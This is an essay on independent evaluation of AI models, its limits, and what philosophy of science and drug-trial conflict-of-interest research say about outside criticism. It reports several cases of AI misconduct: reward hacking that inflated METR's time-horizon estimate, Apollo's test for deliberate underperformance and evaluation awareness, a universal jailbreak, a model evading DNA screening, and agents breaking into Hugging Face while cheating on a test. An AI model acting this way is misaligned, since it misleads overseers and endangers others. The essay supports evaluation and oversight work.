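# Independent third-party evaluation of AI models and what it adds to knowledge about them

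## What is independent evaluation of an AI model, and who does it?

Independent evaluation of an AI model is testing or review by people outside the company that built it. Evaluators look at what the model can do (find a security hole in software, for example), what it tends to do (mislead its user to finish a task), and what its safeguards prevent it from doing. The practice is recent and developed around the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) sell to the public. It exists because most of what people know about those models comes first from the companies that make them.

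Developers often publish a system card with a new model. The card describes the model and reports how it did in tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The developer chooses those tests, runs them, and decides which results to publish. It can give little detail about how it got the results, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to a write-up by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy.

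OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and amended it on 9 September. In the amendment, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests (tests of whether the model behaves as its makers intend) it had built after training the model. It also expanded on the tests' limits: a model that shows no failures in them may still fail elsewhere. Both points matter for judging the results, and OpenAI did well to record the change publicly, but people who read the card in the first week had a less clear account.

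A developer's own tests still have value, because its staff know the model better than anyone and have more computing power to test it with. But an outsider who has only the system card can't easily tell careful tests from careless or flattering ones.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An outside test helps with this, though the developer is involved in nearly every step. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release on 26 June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives enough detail to follow the work from start to finish.

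Every evaluation starts from a claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts claims into three kinds: that a model can do something when testers draw out its best performance, that one model beats another under equal conditions, or that a safeguard withstands a given attack. SecureBio mostly tested the first kind, measuring how much the model could help with dangerous biology if nothing held it back. This required a model without safeguards, which only OpenAI could supply. OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous questions and provided several checkpoints (snapshots of the model at different stages). One checkpoint also came in a "railfree" variant, which lacks the trained habit of refusing. SecureBio had to rely on what it was told about the main checkpoint, which it says "was stated to be the representative launch candidate".

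SecureBio chose the tasks. It used four sets of hard questions from biology research and laboratory work, and three agentic benchmarks, in which the model has to plan, write code and use tools over many steps. One agentic task is to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. Another is to design DNA sequences that evade the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. SecureBio's own virologists, molecular biologists and bioinformaticians then questioned the railfree model by hand. OpenAI still has an indirect influence on this step because, as the developer, it is in the best position to know whether test questions or their answers got into the training data, a problem known as contamination.

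Results can also depend on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries. SecureBio ran the model both with and without Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. On World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, the model scored 68% either way. The harness can make a large difference on longer tasks. OpenAI points out that a model may finish a job in a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one. OpenAI now asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. This is reasonable advice, but it also means the developer helps set the conditions of the test.

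Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI made suggestions about elicitation, but SecureBio made the final decisions on method. The amount of effort can change the result. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, raised the budget in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. An evaluator who runs short of time or computing credit, both of which the developer often supplies, will therefore report a lower score, which makes the model look safer if the test measures a dangerous skill.

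Scoring multiple-choice questions is mechanical. For open-ended answers, UK AISI uses a second language model as grader, gives it a marking scheme written by domain experts, and calibrates it against human graders, as it explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Even scores that look sound can be wrong. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. It first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, where the model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Some checks, such as looking for a model that underperforms on purpose, require the model's reasoning traces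 (the record of its intermediate steps), and the developer decides which outsiders may read them.

The railfree model SecureBio tested set a record on the DNA screening task by finding a known way around one commercial screening algorithm on most attempts. SecureBio judged the method inconvenient for a real attacker. The launch candidate, which had its refusals in place, declined the task. After the limited release, SecureBio tested how reliably those refusals hold and found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. The DNA screening refusal alone would therefore give too favorable a picture. OpenAI alone decided to begin giving customers access, and it did so before the 66% result was available.

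Good scores can need as much interpretation as bad ones. Apollo Research, a nonprofit-style research group that tests models for scheming, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't hiding its abilities. But Apollo saw moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples from this test, and in none of the comparison samples.

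The last step is publication. SecureBio published its full report on its own website, where anyone can compare it with OpenAI's system card. Outside testers cannot always count on being able to do this. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published by OpenAI, includes sample contract terms that require the assessor to get the company's written approval before publishing.

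### First, second and third parties

The usual terms come from other industries. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In a second-party evaluation, a contractor hired by the developer tests it. In a third-party evaluation, the tester is independent of the developer. It's better to think of these as ranges on a scale of independence than as separate categories.

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, one whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By the definitions above, this is second-party evaluation, regardless of the label in the announcement. OpenAI calls all its outside assessors third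 parties and offers to pay them all, though some decline and no payment depends on the result. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access and free tokens from the companies whose models it tests.

Some evaluators test models without asking the developer's permission. Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 were partnerships with a developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Testing without the developer's help is much easier when the weights are public, which helps explain the pattern. A tester who has no agreement with the developer of a closed model gets roughly the same access as a paying customer, with the same filters.

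Independence and access therefore tend to conflict, and the label "third-party" does not fully establish that an evaluator is independent. It also matters who picked the evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, as experts pointed out in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

People also use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" interchangeably. An evaluation tests or reviews some property of a model. Verification checks whether a developer's statement is true, or at least whether the evidence supports it. METR did this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are. Among other things, METR assessed whether Anthropic had given adequate information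 for its major claims. An audit is broader. The auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information that the public doesn't have.

An audit in that sense needs a standard to audit against, and standards are the field's weakest area. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum conditions for their work, but evaluators told NPR that no common standards govern how they deal with developers or what goes into their reports. In its first year, UK AISI thought the science was too immature for evaluations to certify any system as safe. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", wording that allows quite different amounts of scrutiny.

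### What outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are the large developers, lists three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The list is helpful, though it starts from what is useful to the developers.

The first is confirmation, in which outsiders examine the developer's own tests by re-running them, reviewing the methods, or tracing the reasoning from results to conclusions. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous. OpenAI ran the experiment itself because few outsiders had the infrastructure, and asked external assessors to criticise the methods over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the rest. This kind of review can expose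 a badly designed test, but it can't reveal errors that show up only when somebody runs the test, a limit the Forum acknowledges.

Robustness means examining the same question with a different method. UK AISI's expert testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that produced harmful hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI had provided. They used Codex to build a custom harness that carried the pattern from one conversation turn to the next. Testing with simpler prompts might well have missed how severe the attack could become.

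In supplementation, outside experts contribute their knowledge to a developer's own assessment. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a model that doesn't refuse any requests. The specialists scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Their input makes the assessment better informed, but the developer still controls it.

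### The kinds of evaluator

The whole field consists of a few dozen organisations, by the estimate that Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, gave NPR.

| Kind | Examples | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce | Tests of autonomy, deception and loss of control; reviews of developers' claims |
| Government institutes | UK AISI, US CAISI | Tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks, often before release |
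| Benchmark keepers | Epoch AI, ARC Prize | Shared sets of tasks on which anyone can compare models |
| Commercial firms | Artificial Analysis, Vals AI, Accenture | Published rankings; evaluation under contract |
| Academic groups | Researchers at MIT, Stanford and Princeton | New test methods; flaws in systems already in use |

The rows overlap. Apollo Research, for instance, also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Government institutes have access to national-security expertise that the others lack, and they cooperate across borders. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. Benchmark keepers provide a common measure for comparing models, which a one-off test of one model cannot. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes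 extending this idea by having developers give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on many companies' models and publish the results while keeping the questions secret.

University researchers often test products that are already on sale, without any agreement with the developer. Reporting a flaw can be harder for them than finding it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and found that many researchers didn't know which systems existed or which applied to their case. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. If a flaw affects several companies' models, researchers may need to file a separate form with each company, and companies rarely pass on the reports they receive.

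### From GPT-4 to the agreements of autumn 2026

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a small team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which later became METR, test early versions for signs that the model could act on its own. It was clear at the time that these tests were limited. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (extra training to bring out hidden abilities) before anyone could reliably judge the risks. METR has described its early work with companies as informal pilots.

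Governments were next to set up evaluators. Britain began building its institute in November 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart. A year later the two institutes ran their first joint pre-release test, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the non-expert hacking tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones, as FedScoop reported in *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, and the testers got it to give answers that its safeguards should have stopped. In 2025 both institutes dropped "Safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States.

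Outside evaluators gained deeper access over the same period. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates for its o3 model in 2025. That access addresses the first half of ARC's earlier complaint. From GPT-5 onwards, METR and Apollo Research could also read reasoning traces. The focus of evaluation then began to shift to AI agents that developers use inside their own companies, which are the subject of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that report.

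In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, documented the incident. By September Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Under an agreement Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR employees now have nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. In November OpenAI announced narrower pilots for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Outside testers did not have the finished model in 2023. By 2026 their colleagues were complaining that they had no access to the company's Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

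## Why should criticism by others produce better knowledge?

Letting outsiders inspect a model takes up a developer's staff time and puts its secrets at risk. The usual justification is that people who didn't make a claim are better placed to find what is wrong with it. Philosophers and sociologists of science have debated this idea since long before AI existed, and they disagree about how criticism improves knowledge. Evaluators need ways to detect cheating if criticism works mainly by catching cheats. But if it works by exposing assumptions that a developer's staff don't know they are making, evaluators also need to think differently from the developer, and that is much harder to specify in a contract.

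### Mill, Popper and Merton

The classic argument for the value of criticism is in chapter 2 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that people make mistakes even about things they feel sure of, so feeling sure doesn't entitle anyone to act on a belief. In his view, they are entitled to act on it when others have been free to criticise it and nobody has managed to refute it. He thought even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were free to question it. A belief protected from questions might be just as true, but the people who hold it would have no good way of knowing.

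Mill also saw that agreement can mislead. He observed that people who distrust their own judgement tend to rely on "the world", by which they mean the part of it they happen to meet, such as their party, sect or church. He thought people need to hear objections from those who believe them and will argue for them in earnest, rather than second-hand. A company's own red team (staff who attack the model to find its failures) does useful work, but on Mill's account it is only a substitute for critics who really think the company is wrong.

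According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), Mill expected criticism to improve people's beliefs and their reasons for holding them, while Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, expected it only to weed out false theories. Weeding them out is partly a matter of logic, since a theory that implies something false is itself false. It is also social, because someone has to look for the false implication, and a theory's author is rarely the person most eager to look.

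In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper concluded that scientific objectivity comes from scientists criticising one another in public, not from their being impartial, since they are often partisans of their own ideas. He imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island and writes papers full of correct results. Popper denied that this would be science, because nobody but Crusoe could check the work or correct his prejudices. A developer's test that no outsider can repeat is in much the same position, because its readers can't tell whether it was done carefully and its results are right.

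The sociologist Robert Merton thought the safeguard came from institutions. In a 1942 essay he described norms that he thought scientific communities enforce, including disinterestedness and organized skepticism. He attributed disinterestedness to accountability rather than unusual selflessness. Scientists want fame and promotion like anyone else, but they answer to expert colleagues who can check their work, so fudging results tends not to benefit them. Organized skepticism means that the community doesn't accept a claim until it has examined the evidence, whoever makes the claim. An AI developer's safety staff may well hold both norms personally, but nothing binds their employer to them, and the employer decides which results to release.

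These accounts give good reasons to want critics. They help less with a group of able, honest critics who all overlook the same mistake.

### Longino on the assumptions a community shares

Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, built her account around that problem. She developed it in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). Her shorter essay *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004) goes through the main steps.

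Her argument begins with what philosophers call underdetermination, which means that data alone don't determine which hypothesis is correct. Suppose a researcher finds that exposure to some hormone is correlated with some behaviour. That correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones are causes in such processes and not by-products of them. Someone who doesn't make that assumption can accept all the data and still reject the conclusion.

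METR's revised time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 shows the same gap. METR first estimated 13 hours, assuming that the model had done the work whenever it passed a task. Reviewers found that this was false for some tasks, and the estimate fell even though the records of what the model did hadn't changed.

Every researcher needs such assumptions. They are neither self-evident nor logically true, and a researcher who keeps asking what supports them eventually reaches some for which he has no evidence. Interests and values can also enter through these assumptions. In a passage from her 1990 book that Levisohn (2001) quotes, Longino asked what keeps knowledge from being "the arbitrary expression of subjective desires" if assumptions determine what counts as evidence.

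An honest researcher can watch carefully for her own biases and still hold the ones that everybody around her holds, because people take most background assumptions for granted without stating them. Criticism from colleagues will catch an assumption peculiar to her, but not one that they share. Longino also worries that this criticism may strengthen a shared assumption, because the assumption seems to have survived a process that everyone trusts.

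So objectivity, for Longino, belongs to communities more than to individuals, and it requires criticism from people who don't share the assumption in question. By her definition, a claim is acceptable to a community at a given time if data evident to that community support it, in the light of reasoning and assumptions that have survived criticism from as many perspectives as are available to the community. The way the community conducts discussion must also meet certain conditions. She calls a claim justified in the narrow sense if it has survived criticism from every perspective inside the community, and in the broad sense if it has also survived criticism from those outside. Even broad justification is provisional, because people not yet born may find a mistake.

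Her historical evidence includes primate research, where from the 1970s feminist scientists brought in new observations and drew new connections between known ones. The case fits the theory well, but we can't tell from one field how often research improves after new people arrive.

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) makes a related criticism of AI benchmarks by comparing them with IQ tests. "Intelligence" both describes people and praises them, so deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves judging which abilities are worth having. Some psychologists tried to avoid this judgement by defining their object of study statistically, as Spearman's *g*, a hidden factor inferred from correlations between people's scores on different mental tasks. But *g* doesn't settle which narrower abilities deserve a test. Benchmark designers face that choice whenever they select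 tasks, and a popular benchmark then influences what developers build next. If every evaluator adopts the same choice, even careful scoring will leave it unquestioned.

Repeating a test doesn't necessarily help either. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) warns that researchers with similar approaches may replicate one another's findings because their methods vary so little. Suppose, for illustration, that three evaluators each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it about once in a thousand cases. If half of that 10% comes from a flaw in a harness they all use, they will all miss it about 5% of the time, or fifty times as often, and three reassuring reports will be only slightly better evidence than one.

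### The four conditions, applied to AI evaluation

Longino names four conditions for a community's criticism to be effective: venues for criticism, uptake, public standards, and what she calls tempered equality of intellectual authority. She wrote them for scientific communities and allows that they may need revision, but they are still a demanding checklist for AI evaluation.

Critics need venues where the right people will read them. Science has journals and peer review, which work imperfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 review by Lee and colleagues that documents bias by gender, language, nationality and prestige, and poor agreement between reviewers. An AI evaluation system would need a recognised place where outside reports appear next to the system cards they criticise and developers can't block them. An evaluator can now publish a report on its own website,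 as SecureBio did, but someone who reads only the system card may never see it. The evaluation system would also need a common channel for people without a contract to report flaws they find.

Longino also requires **uptake**, which means that a community must not only hear criticism but also change its beliefs over time in response to the discussion. A developer can meet this requirement without accepting every objection. OpenAI came reasonably close when it replied to the assessors of gpt-oss, but it did so voluntarily. An evaluation system would need to require written replies by a deadline and schedule tests early enough for the results to affect the release decision. SecureBio's refusal results for GPT-5.6 Sol came too late for that because customers already had access to the model.

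**Public standards.** Critics and the people they criticise need standards that both can appeal to, or they won't address each other's arguments. Longino's standards include a community's aims, background assumptions, rules of method and ethical guidelines. In AI evaluation, they would have to cover how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, what counts as cheating on a task, and which result would be bad enough to stop a release. The last of these is the most important to write down before the test, because a developer who has seen the score can find a reason to call it tolerable. The voluntary AEF-1 conditions are a start on standards for how evaluators should work. The standards must stay open to criticism, so developers shouldn't be the only ones who can revise them.

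**Tempered equality** requires that any perspective start with a presumed capacity to contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as perhaps the most controversial of the four conditions. A person or group can lose that standing by refusing to engage with criticism, but fame, money or a job at a prestigious company doesn't earn anyone extra standing at the start. Current practice in AI falls furthest short on this condition, because developers choose which outsiders get deep access. Even if they choose very good people, they are unlikely to choose those whose assumptions differ most from their own, and those are the critics Longino's argument calls for. Meeting the condition would take a selection process that the developer doesn't run, and probably money for critics whom no developer would think of inviting. In a field of a few dozen organisations, evaluators may well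 share blind spots even when all of them are financially independent.

### Can self-interest do the same work?

Longino's conditions require people to answer criticism they would rather ignore. David Hull, a philosopher of biology, thought self-interest was mostly enough to make scientists behave well. In *Science as a Process* (1988), he argued that scientists want recognition and get it when others use their work. A scientist caught cheating loses her reputation, and with it her grants, collaborators and prizes. On this view, these rewards and punishments lead scientists to report their research honestly even if none of them is especially virtuous.

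This argument assumes that cheats get caught. When detection is unlikely, the desire for credit gives scientists as much reason to cheat as to be honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists frauds that lasted for years. Cyril Burt falsified data on class and intelligence, and 12 years passed before anyone debunked Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claims linking the MMR vaccine to autism. The encyclopedia also cites work by John Ioannidis and collaborators, who found that scientists seldom try to replicate results and that contradicted results persist in the literature.

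Hull's mechanism depends on someone being able to detect misreported results, which is harder still with AI models. Another evaluator could repeat SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol only if OpenAI supplied the same checkpoint. An outsider working alone would therefore be unlikely to expose a developer that skewed its own results on such a model in its favor.

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, saw a different benefit in ambition, which is that it can spread researchers across several approaches. In an invented example, nine researchers can attack a problem with method A, which has a 60% chance of working, or method B, which has a 30% chance. The methods succeed or fail independently, and extra people don't improve the odds of either. If all nine choose A because it is the better method, they have a 60% chance of solving the problem.

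Now suppose each method that works carries a prize, which its users split. If all nine people work on A, each can expect about 7% of a prize, while the first to switch to B could expect 30%. People will keep switching until six work on A and three on B, when everybody can expect 10%. The community now fails only when both methods fail, which happens 28% of the time, so its chance of success has risen to 72%, although nobody was trying to help it.

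Kitcher develops the general version in *The Advancement of Science* (1993). Michael Strevens, another philosopher, traced the effect to the rule that credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first, which pushes people towards problems that others have left alone. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected that real scientists don't know enough about the odds, or about what their colleagues are doing, to calculate which problem offers them the best chance of credit. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that ambition produces the *best* spread of effort, but a community can still gain when some of its members pursue approaches that look less promising. For AI evaluation, this is a reason not to have every funder pay for the same popular kind of test, even if it's the best available.

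### When sharing results does harm

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives a small example in which it is a mistake for critics to share everything they find as quickly as possible.

Four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment he or she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one. The other two produce no new evidence, because everyone already knows how well the old treatment works. Suppose the new treatment really is better, but by bad luck both tests come out slightly against it, each with a result that is one and a half times as likely if the treatment is worse. After all four pool the results, their probabilities fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Everyone is now below 50%, so nobody tests the new treatment again and the community never finds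 out that it is better.

With Zollman's numbers, this happens 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her confidence would still have been about 56%. She would have run another trial, which might have corrected the mistake.

Zollman then ran computer simulations with larger groups and different patterns of communication. In a "cycle", researchers are arranged in a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results. In a "complete" network, everyone sees everyone's results. A "wheel" is a cycle plus one central person who communicates with all the others. Over 10,000 runs for each setting, the cycle reached the truth most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was much faster when it did succeed. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people and found broadly the same trade-off between reliability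 and speed.

The reason is that unlucky results spread through a network and can turn people away from the better option. After disappointing results, about four times as many people switched away from it in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When just one person was still testing the better option, the complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable one to have nobody testing it in the next round.

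In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) connects this with the history of peptic ulcers. Doctors blamed stomach acid for decades, until a new staining method revealed the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Earlier researchers had considered a bacterial cause and dropped it, perhaps too soon. Zollman finds that a rival theory can be kept alive long enough either by limiting the information researchers receive or by giving them extreme beliefs that are hard to shift. Doing both at once makes the disagreement permanent, so stubbornness helps only up to a point.

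*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports a rerun of Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings. In Zollman's originals, the two options were extremely hard to tell apart, because the better one succeeded 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%. When Rosenstock and colleagues widened that difference even modestly, the advantage of sparse networks often vanished. It also shrank with more researchers or larger batches of data. On easier problems, limiting communication only slowed the researchers down. Rosenstock and colleagues still think the effect could occur in a real community, but they see much less reason to expect it.

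AI evaluation has some of the features that make the effect more likely. There are few evaluators, and some dangerous behaviours are so rare that a safe model and an unsafe one give nearly the same results in a short test. But an automated test can run thousands of times, and a batch that large removes the problem. The worry therefore applies most to slow, expensive work such as expert red teaming, where two or three disappointing attempts might persuade everybody to stop.

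A new simulation suggests that the effect of communication between scientists depends on what they share. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, gave simulated scientists two theories of burning: the old one, in which burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and the modern one, in which they take up oxygen. Half the scientists observed how much gas a burning material absorbed, and half observed how its mass changed. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers kept favouring phlogiston, even though the mass observers had strong evidence against it. When they also shared how strongly the evidence so far favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen.

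More sharing helped in Hallgren and colleagues' simulations but hurt in Zollman's. This is probably largely because the scientists in the first keep receiving observations whatever they believe, while those in Zollman's stop testing an option once they lose confidence in it. Zollman notes that passive observers could still receive evidence about an abandoned treatment. Both simulations are very simple, and neither includes anyone who invents a third theory. But together they suggest that evaluators should publish freely and that someone should keep funding tests after the early results look settled. In UK AISI's hacking exercise, for example, anyone who had stopped at the first token budget would have underestimated what the models could do.

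A second lesson from the phlogiston result is that evaluators who exchange only scores may never discover that they interpret the scores differently. They also need to explain how well their interpretation has held up so far, and against which alternatives.

### Objections and hard cases

Kitcher and Longino argued over *The Fate of Knowledge* in print in 2002. Much of their disagreement is already visible in Kitcher's 1993 book, which proposes that, in any community at any time, a change of belief is rational only if the process behind it succeeds at least as often as any other process humans have used. Meeting Longino's four conditions doesn't guarantee rationality by that standard, because one would still have to find out how often communities that meet them reach the truth. Freedman (2009) makes a related objection, that objectivity in Longino's sense is only agreement on standards specific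 to a particular context.

Longino replies that nobody can stand outside every perspective and count the successes. Counting needs assumptions too, and only further criticism can test those. (She also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, so its account of her rivals comes from a party to the dispute.)

Each view is right about some questions in AI evaluation. If an evaluator reports that a model can't do something and users get it to do that a month later, the evaluator was wrong by any standard. Such cases add up to a track record, and it would be odd to trust an evaluator with a bad one just because its procedures were good. But some important questions, such as how a model would behave in a crisis that hasn't happened yet, have no outcomes to check, so we have to rely mostly on the quality of the criticism.

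Miriam Solomon, a philosopher who also treats rationality as a property of communities, doubts that discussion is the main thing that makes them rational. In *Social Empiricism* (2001) she argues that a community is rational if it keeps every theory that explains something no rival can, and if its members' biases are suitably spread out. Individuals can be stubborn, and a scientist who clings to a losing theory can even help the community, because she keeps in view the data that only her theory explains. Pressure to agree may cause people to overlook such data. Solomon later studied consensus conferences called by the US National Institutes of Health and found that they didn't resolve scientific disagreements. They mostly took place after researchers had agreed, and served to inform doctors, insurers and the public.

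Her argument is a good reason for evaluators who disagree about a model to publish separate reports instead of negotiating a joint one. Discussion is still necessary, because a wide spread of biases wouldn't have corrected METR's 13-hour figure if nobody had looked at how the model passed its tasks. Someone also eventually has to decide whether to release the model. Longino considers a similar case, the strength of materials for storing nuclear waste, where officials can't leave the question open forever. She advises that even then they should not take a string of successes as proof that one account is correct, and the same advice applies to a developer whose model has passed a long list of tests.

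Some critics argue in bad faith. Opponents of limits on fossil fuels have exploited the complexity of climate science to spread doubt about it, and an AI company could attack a rival's safety tests for commercial reasons, or demand endless refinements to an evaluation that it wants to delay. Longino uses the word "tempered" because critics who ignore the replies they receive lose their claim to further attention. She also limits what a critic can achieve just by pointing out that an assumption lacks proof. People may keep the assumption, though they should hold it with less confidence, unless it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's aims and other commitments.

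This is a sensible rule because it judges critics by their conduct in the argument, and a critic with bad motives can still be right. But somebody has to decide that a critic has stopped engaging, and the people being criticized will be tempted to decide this too early. Answering also takes time, which a company with hundreds of staff can spare more easily than a small nonprofit, so a developer can wear an evaluator down without breaking the rule.

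The hardest case is a critic who can't see the evidence, which happens even without secrecy. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) pointed out that large physics experiments depend on so many specialists that no single participant understands all the evidence for the result, so they have to trust each other. Torsten Wilholt (2013) argued that this trust involves more than honesty and competence. Every study trades off false alarms against missed effects, and researchers make that trade according to which mistake they consider worse. Relying on someone's result therefore also means trusting that they weighed the two mistakes roughly as you would. A developer and the public may well weigh them differently, since a false alarm about a model costs the developer sales, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people.

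A critic who hasn't seen the evidence can still look for bad reasoning and point out missing tests. But the assumptions Longino worries about are often in details such as which runs the developer discarded or how it scored a borderline answer. Her definition requires data that are evident to the community, so a safety claim that rests on confidential results could be acceptable at most to the small group that has seen them, while everyone else has to rely on what that group reports.

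Letting a trusted evaluator read the confidential material makes the group examining it larger and more varied, but doesn't give the public the evidence. Readers must then trust the evaluator instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if they can judge the evaluator more easily. They can judge it much better if its report explains what the developer withheld and which kind of mistake the evaluator tried hardest to avoid.

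## What do conflicts of interest do to findings in other fields?

People have a conflict of interest when others rely on their judgement and they have a stake or loyalty that could make it less reliable. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, define it similarly and point out that having such an interest doesn't mean acting on it. They counted conflicts of interest in AI research and found that about 28% of papers on language processing had an author with a company affiliation, but they didn't measure how this affected the results. Researchers in medicine and auditing have tried to measure the effect of conflicts in their own fields.

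### Drug and device trials

Drug and medical device companies pay for many of the trials that test their products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane systematic review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, brings together 75 papers that compared these trials with trials that had other funding. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

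Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked. If half of the other trials had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.17 to 1.37, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (interval 1.19 to 1.51). Only four papers compared findings on harms, and their interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

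Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored medical trials did at least about as well as unsponsored ones on the standard checklists reviewers use to assess risk of bias. The two did about equally well on whether patients were assigned to groups in a random order, whether staff could foresee the next patient's group, how many patients dropped out, and whether any measured outcomes went unreported. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment (ratio 1.25). Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that the standard tools don't detect.

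They did find that conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored trials than in other trials (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98), so a doctor who reads only the conclusion may get too favorable an impression of the product.

In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" of bias. That seems too strong, since her review grades the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

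The pattern also appears in more recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of the 106 funded jointly with others (80%). Both figures are high partly because these are highly cited trials and doctors tend to cite successes, so the difference between them is more informative. Openness about methods made no clear difference, as results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials whose full protocol was available and in 84% of the rest.

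### Nutrition research

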